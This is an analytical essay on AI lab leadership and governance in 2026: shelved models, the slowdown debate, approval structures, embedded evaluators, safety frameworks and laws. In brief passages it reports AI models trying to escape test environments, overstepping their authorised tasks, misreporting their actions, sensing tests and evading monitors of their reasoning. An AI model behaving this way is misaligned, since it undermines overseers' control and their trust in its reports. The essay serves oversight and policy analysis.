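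OpenAI and Anthropic were by then examining tens of thousands of episodes, but that number is hard to interpret. Many happened in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, some were failed attempts, and most aren't known to have harmed anyone. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model, for instance, tried to escape in 1.5% of test runs where escaping was the only way to finish the task. The number also depends on how much a company tests, because more testing finds more incidents.

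### The model OpenAI shelved

On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months. Three days later it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within its authorised task, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately.

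This is the best decision in OpenAI's recent record. The company gave up a finished product because of its own test results, before the model had hurt any customers. Founder control is supposed to make such decisions possible, although OpenAI's chief executive has no controlling votes.

Still, the decision was easier than it looks. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it had new products to sell. It was also under intense scrutiny, since the government-website incidents had become public three days earlier and Brockman was about to sign the White House accord. A much less careful leader might have made the same choice that week. Outsiders would learn more from how OpenAI treats a similar test result when it is not under public scrutiny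 and a rival has just taken the lead.

### The slowdown debate

Staff at the labs were worried before most of this became public. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI research done by AI could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, though they didn't call for one.

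In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads part of its safety research, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. He said the company didn't yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He said he had changed his mind because AI was now speeding up AI research and because the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could behave. He thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger, though by "pacing" he did not mean halting training. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators whatever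 its rivals did, but it did not commit to slowing down alone.

Amodei's rivals quickly agreed with him, whatever critics thought of his motives. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." According to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, Altman told his staff that OpenAI was considering slowing down. He also promised to admit evaluators. Hassabis supported the direction but said the details needed work. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, asked what the companies would do differently while they kept competing.

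The US government didn't help them coordinate. Trump said that the country would not be "putting on brakes", and the voluntary accord that followed let the companies decide the pace. On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, takes the firings as a sign that the company would tolerate only limited dissent. But she also describes researchers as having extraordinary influence because they are hard to replace. Employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting some of it, and Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that researchers had criticised.

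Both companies released new flagship models in November. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later, seven weeks after it had paused training. OpenAI says the new Astra took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But the new model was also harder to check in some ways. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's safety report as finding that it showed more signs of knowing when it was in a test, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

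On 24 November Mills reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be made safe to release. More than two dozen people had described the debates to her. Some thought the problems were fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the danger was, and some feared executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even at a cost. It also said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

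Two dozen sources are a small share of the staff at two large companies, and people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues. But these sources know the unreleased models, which hardly anyone outside the companies can examine. Their fears are also consistent with what both companies have said in public.

### Judgment or competition

The leaders may have judged the danger well in these months, but competition stopped them from acting on it. Suppose two labs each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing. Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3. Better judgment doesn't solve this problem, because even leaders who understand it perfectly still gain more by racing.

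Much of the evidence fits this reading. Four rival leaders agreed that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, and within ten weeks both OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing in eleven months, a commitment to speed that is hard to reverse. The Decoder reports that in June Anthropic released a new model in the same week that Amodei called for a government power to block dangerous models, shortly after the company filed draft papers for its share listing.

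However, OpenAI paused training twice without waiting for anyone else and still had a new flagship model on sale in November. A lab can evidently survive a short pause. Slowing for a year would lose it much more, but no leader has tried anything between a few weeks and a year. Leaders have to judge how much delay their company can survive, and those who have spent years trying to win may overestimate what they would lose by waiting.

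Competition is an even weaker excuse for failing to notice the incidents. Anthropic needed two days to find break-ins that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. Checking test records for signs of internet access would hardly have lost it the lead. OpenAI said that its new controls would slow research, but it had seen strange traffic in May and could have investigated then.

The record seems to show both problems. A leader with good judgment probably can't slow the whole industry from inside one company, and the leaders deserve some credit for saying so and asking for rules that would bind them. But they also missed warnings they could have caught by ordering checks at their own companies. Amodei's change of mind between June and September is encouraging because he responded to bad news instead of explaining it away, though his company ran its check only after an attack on another company.

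### What a fair scorecard would need

This record is too small to rank the leaders. Suppose two equally good forecasters make five predictions each, and each prediction has a 60% chance of being right. About one time in five, one forecaster will get at least four right while the other gets at most two. The table also includes only well-known forecasts. A fair sample would include every dated forecast a leader made over several years, and an outsider would decide in advance what counted as a success.

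The record of incidents has the opposite bias, since companies look worse when they disclose their failures, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done at length. Much less is public about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which may have had fewer incidents or may have searched less thoroughly. To compare companies, an independent body would need to run the same search on all of them and report the number of incidents per thousand test runs and how long each incident went unnoticed.

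Decisions need a different kind of record. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every company to publish who made a decision, when the arrangement took effect, something measurable, and whether anyone has used or tested the power to stop. They think the number of decisions that changed after someone objected is more informative than the number of stops. A count of bad outcomes would also be easy to game, just as a surgeon can keep his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. Reviewers should therefore judge each decision on what the company knew at the time.

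For GPT-6.1 Astra, the date, the two evaluations and the fact that OpenAI stopped are already public. A full entry would also record who first objected, whether Altman needed persuading, and how many other models went on sale despite similar results.

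## Ways to limit how much depends on one leader's judgment

A full record of past decisions would help outsiders judge a lab leader, but it would take years to build. In the meantime, companies and governments can structure decisions about frontier risks so that one person's mistake does less damage.

### One approval or several

Anyone who reviews releases can err by approving an unsafe one or by blocking a safe one. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) showed that the number of each error depends partly on how an organisation combines its members' judgments. In a hierarchy, as the paper defines it, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, while in a polyarchy any one reviewer's approval is enough. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) added committees, in which a set number of members must agree.

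Suppose each reviewer approves 10% of unsafe releases and 95% of safe ones, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| Who must approve | Unsafe releases approved | Safe releases approved |
|---|---|---|
| One leader | 10% | 95% |
| Either of two people | 19% | 99.8% |
| Both of two people | 1% | 90% |
| Any two of three people | 2.8% | 99.3% |

The three-person committee does better than one leader on both counts, but the company has to find and pay two more people whose judgment is as good as the leader's.

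Requiring a second approval isn't always worth it. If 1 in 100 proposed releases is unsafe, then out of 10,000 proposals, a second approval stops 9 more unsafe releases and blocks about 470 more safe ones. A company should require it only if an unsafe release does at least 52 times as much harm as a blocked safe release would have done good. Most business decisions fall below that threshold, so chief executives can reasonably change a price without permission. A release that might help someone start an epidemic probably meets it, especially since a blocked release can usually go ahead later and loses only part of its value.

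If a release needs approval from both the lab's leader and a second reviewer, and each independently misses 10% of unsafe releases, 1% of unsafe releases get through. That rises to 5.5% if the second reviewer copies the leader's verdict half the time. The second reviewer should therefore see the raw evidence and write down a verdict before hearing the leader's.

Sole authority also makes a company depend on how well its leader chooses other people. *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) found that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is centralised. A company that drops its checks because it trusts its current leader may badly need them under the next one.

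### Several companies deciding separately

The AI industry as a whole is a polyarchy, because any one company can release a dangerous model whatever the others think. This exposes it to the unilateralist's curse described by Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg. The table shows how much different changes would lower the 41% risk in the earlier example, where five leaders each have a 1 in 10 chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one.

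| Change | Chance of at least one wrong release |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| One of the five leaders never makes a mistake | 34% |
| All five add a reviewer who copies the leader half the time | 25% |
| All five add an independent reviewer | 5% |

Having mediocre reviewers at all five companies would reduce the risk more than having a perfect leader at one, which would remove only a small part of it.

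Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who could each act alone should still give weight to what the others have decided. For example, a leader who finds that four rivals have held back similar models should ask why. This is good advice, but the leader who most overrates a model's benefits may be the least likely to take it, and rivals rarely explain their reasons.

Each person who can veto a release adds to the chance that a safe one is blocked. If five people each wrongly veto 5% of safe releases, independently of one another, together they block about 23%. One or two well-informed approvers are probably better than a long list of people with vetoes.

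### Deferring only when a leader wants to stop

These results support a policy in which a company accepts its leader's decision to stop but requires someone else's agreement to proceed. A leader who wants to stop may know something that others don't, and a mistaken stop is usually easier to undo than a mistaken release.

Under this rule, a founder could still cancel a profitable release over investors' objections, as Goshen and Hamdani's theory would recommend, but couldn't use the same votes to push a release through. The rule also doesn't require anyone to settle how good the leader's judgment is. If the leader approves 2% of unsafe releases and an independent reviewer approves 10%, both would approve only 0.2% of them, and a leader with better judgment would lower that share further.

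The rule needs a careful definition of stopping. A leader who delays a security fix or ends a monitoring programme is stopping something but making the company less safe. A leader who withholds a model from the public while using it to speed up the company's own research is proceeding with the riskier part, so internal use should need approval too. Silence also has to count as a refusal, whereas at OpenAI a release goes ahead unless the safety committee steps in.

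### What a second approval costs

The most serious objection is that delay can lead to deaths. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers cured only a few years later. If a new model would save 1,000 lives a year, a four-week review would lead to about 77 deaths. If the review makes an accident that would kill a million people 0.01 percentage points less likely, it saves 100 lives on average. The review is worthwhile on these figures, but it wouldn't be if it took six weeks or reduced the risk by half as much.

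Companies can reduce the delay that review causes by letting reviewers start during training. Outside testers have sometimes had less than a week before a release, and sometimes no access at all, so reviewers who began only when a model was finished would either miss a lot or delay the release.

Reviewers may also know less than the people they review. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include the leading labs, reported that few outside organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments. A weak reviewer can still catch dangerous releases. The reviewer in the earlier example wrongly passes 3 in 10 of them but stops the rest. But if that reviewer also approved only 70% of safe releases, about a third of safe releases would fail to get both approvals. So lack of expertise is mainly a reason to expect needless refusals and to pay for better reviewers.

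Rivals who don't wait are harder to deal with. If only one of five companies adds an independent reviewer, the chance of a wrong release somewhere falls from 41% to 35%, and the careful company may lose customers to the other four. Amodei, who wants common rules for labs in democratic countries, notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that labs sign a contract that, like many treaties, takes effect only once a set number have joined. The first lab to sign would then not be bound alone, but the lab most eager to race could still refuse to sign.

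### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are meant to have roughly an employee's access to the company they test. Outsiders used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator. But it is right about the attack, since OpenAI was still testing the agents at the time.

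In October 2026, Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR, the non-profit that had studied the Hugging Face attack (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The Ukrainian news site Internetua (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops and office space. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in categories agreed in advance.

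The first results show how much that exception can cover. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions, saying it might help other AI developers. METR could disclose the removal and describe the important gaps, so readers at least know how much they can't check.

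OpenAI signed up four groups in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

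Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff who haven't been approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

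In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell the public when OpenAI declines to confirm something, which is useful, but readers still might not learn what an employee warned about.

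Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR's willingness to publicise the redactions suggests more independence than Gyges expected, but it doesn't answer the objection about authority. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

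Embedded evaluators can't stop anything themselves, but they could make a second approval much more valuable by reporting directly to the person or committee that gives it. An approver who relies on the leader's summary will often repeat the leader's mistakes, as in the 5.5% example, while one who reads METR's full, unredacted findings has a better chance of noticing what the leader missed.

### Decision records and a tested power to stop

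Rosenbacke and colleagues would turn the evaluator into a supervisor who can stop things. They point out that bank supervisors, whom Amodei offers as a precedent for embedded evaluators, don't depend on the bank for their pay. Bank supervisors can also escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can freeze a product or block a dividend.

Under one proposal, each lab would have an AI supervisor who could stop it from starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set capability level, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. The labs would pay into a common fund so that no company paid its own supervisor, and the supervisor would not report to the chief executive. A concern would go first to a named senior person, then to the board and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

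Rosenbacke and colleagues would also require a written record before each important decision, including early ones such as classing an incident as minor. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse the action. The outcome would be added later. The public would see a summary. Only the supervisor would see the names of those who objected, but anyone who overrode a serious warning would be named publicly. This might make leaders think harder about warnings. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that it might also make leaders choose whatever is easiest to defend.

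The power to stop a company's AI work needs testing, because a power that has never been used may not work. A drill could reveal that nobody knows how to shut down a group of agents at night, or that the supervisor's order goes to someone who has left the company. Ten successful drills would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, so a company would need to repeat them often. The supervisor must also be willing to use the power. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023, and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one.

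Labs could create most of this by contract, without waiting for a new law. But a company that might lose years of work to a stop could withdraw from the contract, and Rosenbacke and colleagues think a lasting system would need legislation. Three of the four work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in seeing it adopted. Rosenbacke and colleagues also say that the theories they draw on don't establish that their proposals would work.

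### What the companies' own rules contain

A company can rely less on its leader's judgment in the moment by deciding beforehand what would make it stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines how far twelve companies' published safety rules do this, scoring each on 65 criteria from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%. OpenAI scored 33%, and the median was 18%.

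| Commitment | Highest score | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for when to proceed | 75% (six companies) | Two companies scored 10% |
| Named owners for risks | 75% (Microsoft) | Nine scored 25% or less |
| Halting development if safeguards fall short | 50% (four companies) | Eight scored 25% or less |
| People who challenge management's decisions | 50% (three companies) | Seven scored 10% or less |
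| Internal audit of AI risks | 50% (Microsoft) | Seven scored 0% |
| Not interfering with outside evaluators' findings | 0% | All twelve scored 0% |

Most companies had fairly clear rules for proceeding, but few named someone accountable for a risk. Many also described drastic steps like pausing development with phrases such as "may consider," which leave the choice to whoever is in charge.

The thresholds were often vague. OpenAI had one of the more precise ones, for AI that improves AI, which applies if progress runs at five times its 2024 pace for several months. But no company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as the maximum share of attempts to bypass them that may succeed. Anthropic and OpenAI also allowed themselves to take rivals' weaker safeguards into account, which could let standards fall across the industry without any one company feeling responsible.

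A threshold is also of little use if the leader can remove it when a model gets close. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft rules included specific limits, which the final version left out in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's limits in tests of hacking ability. Someone other than the leader should therefore have to approve any loosening of a threshold, as with a release.

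Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a threshold based on time. Each lab would publish how long it took to build a model and how long independent reviewers took to check it, and would say in advance which checks must finish before the next step. If building gets faster every year and checking doesn't, the lab is probably leaving more problems unexamined, although a long check isn't necessarily a good one.

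Protecting staff matters because they often see problems first. Stelling and colleagues assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that promised anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and a route to the board for complaints about the officer in charge. They scored it 90%, the same as the rules of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. These protections can help a warning reach someone with power, but they don't make that person act. David Lochridge, for example, took his warning about OceanGate to a federal agency that never investigated it.

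The scores measure what companies had written down by 2025. A company may be more careful than its documents suggest, or may ignore them. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, a non-profit that helped G42 write its rules, and G42 came third. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they assessed. A company could improve a low score by copying the best governance commitment from each of its peers, which would give it 75% on that part of the assessment, where the median was 20%.

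### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI safety. The dates and reporting deadlines here come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), and the audit rule comes from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
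| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

Amodei, whose company supported all three, calls them transparency laws and says it is time to go further. The laws don't require a regulator's approval before a release. California's law does make companies' promises more serious, since a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. But that maximum is less than a millionth of Anthropic's value at its listing, and Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A company can also lower its legal risk by promising less, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to "consider" pausing.

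The European Union goes further with its AI Act, which places duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, and they agree to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, so the company still makes the first decision. The Act itself lets the European Commission order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but an order would probably come too late if a released model had already helped someone make a weapon. This power is also much less useful against a model that a Californian lab keeps for its own research.

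In June 2026, Amodei proposed something closer to a second approval. Qualified outsiders would have to test models above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. He would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism, since an administration could otherwise use the power to punish a company it disliked.

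Amodei compares his proposed testing system to the Federal Aviation Administration's. He would let either a government agency or government-licensed private organisations do the testing. The FAA's approval of the 737 MAX, which relied heavily on Boeing's own employees, shows why the private version needs particular care. A company that can choose and pay its tester has an incentive to pick a lenient one, so the government would need to assign the testers and pay them from a levy on all the labs.
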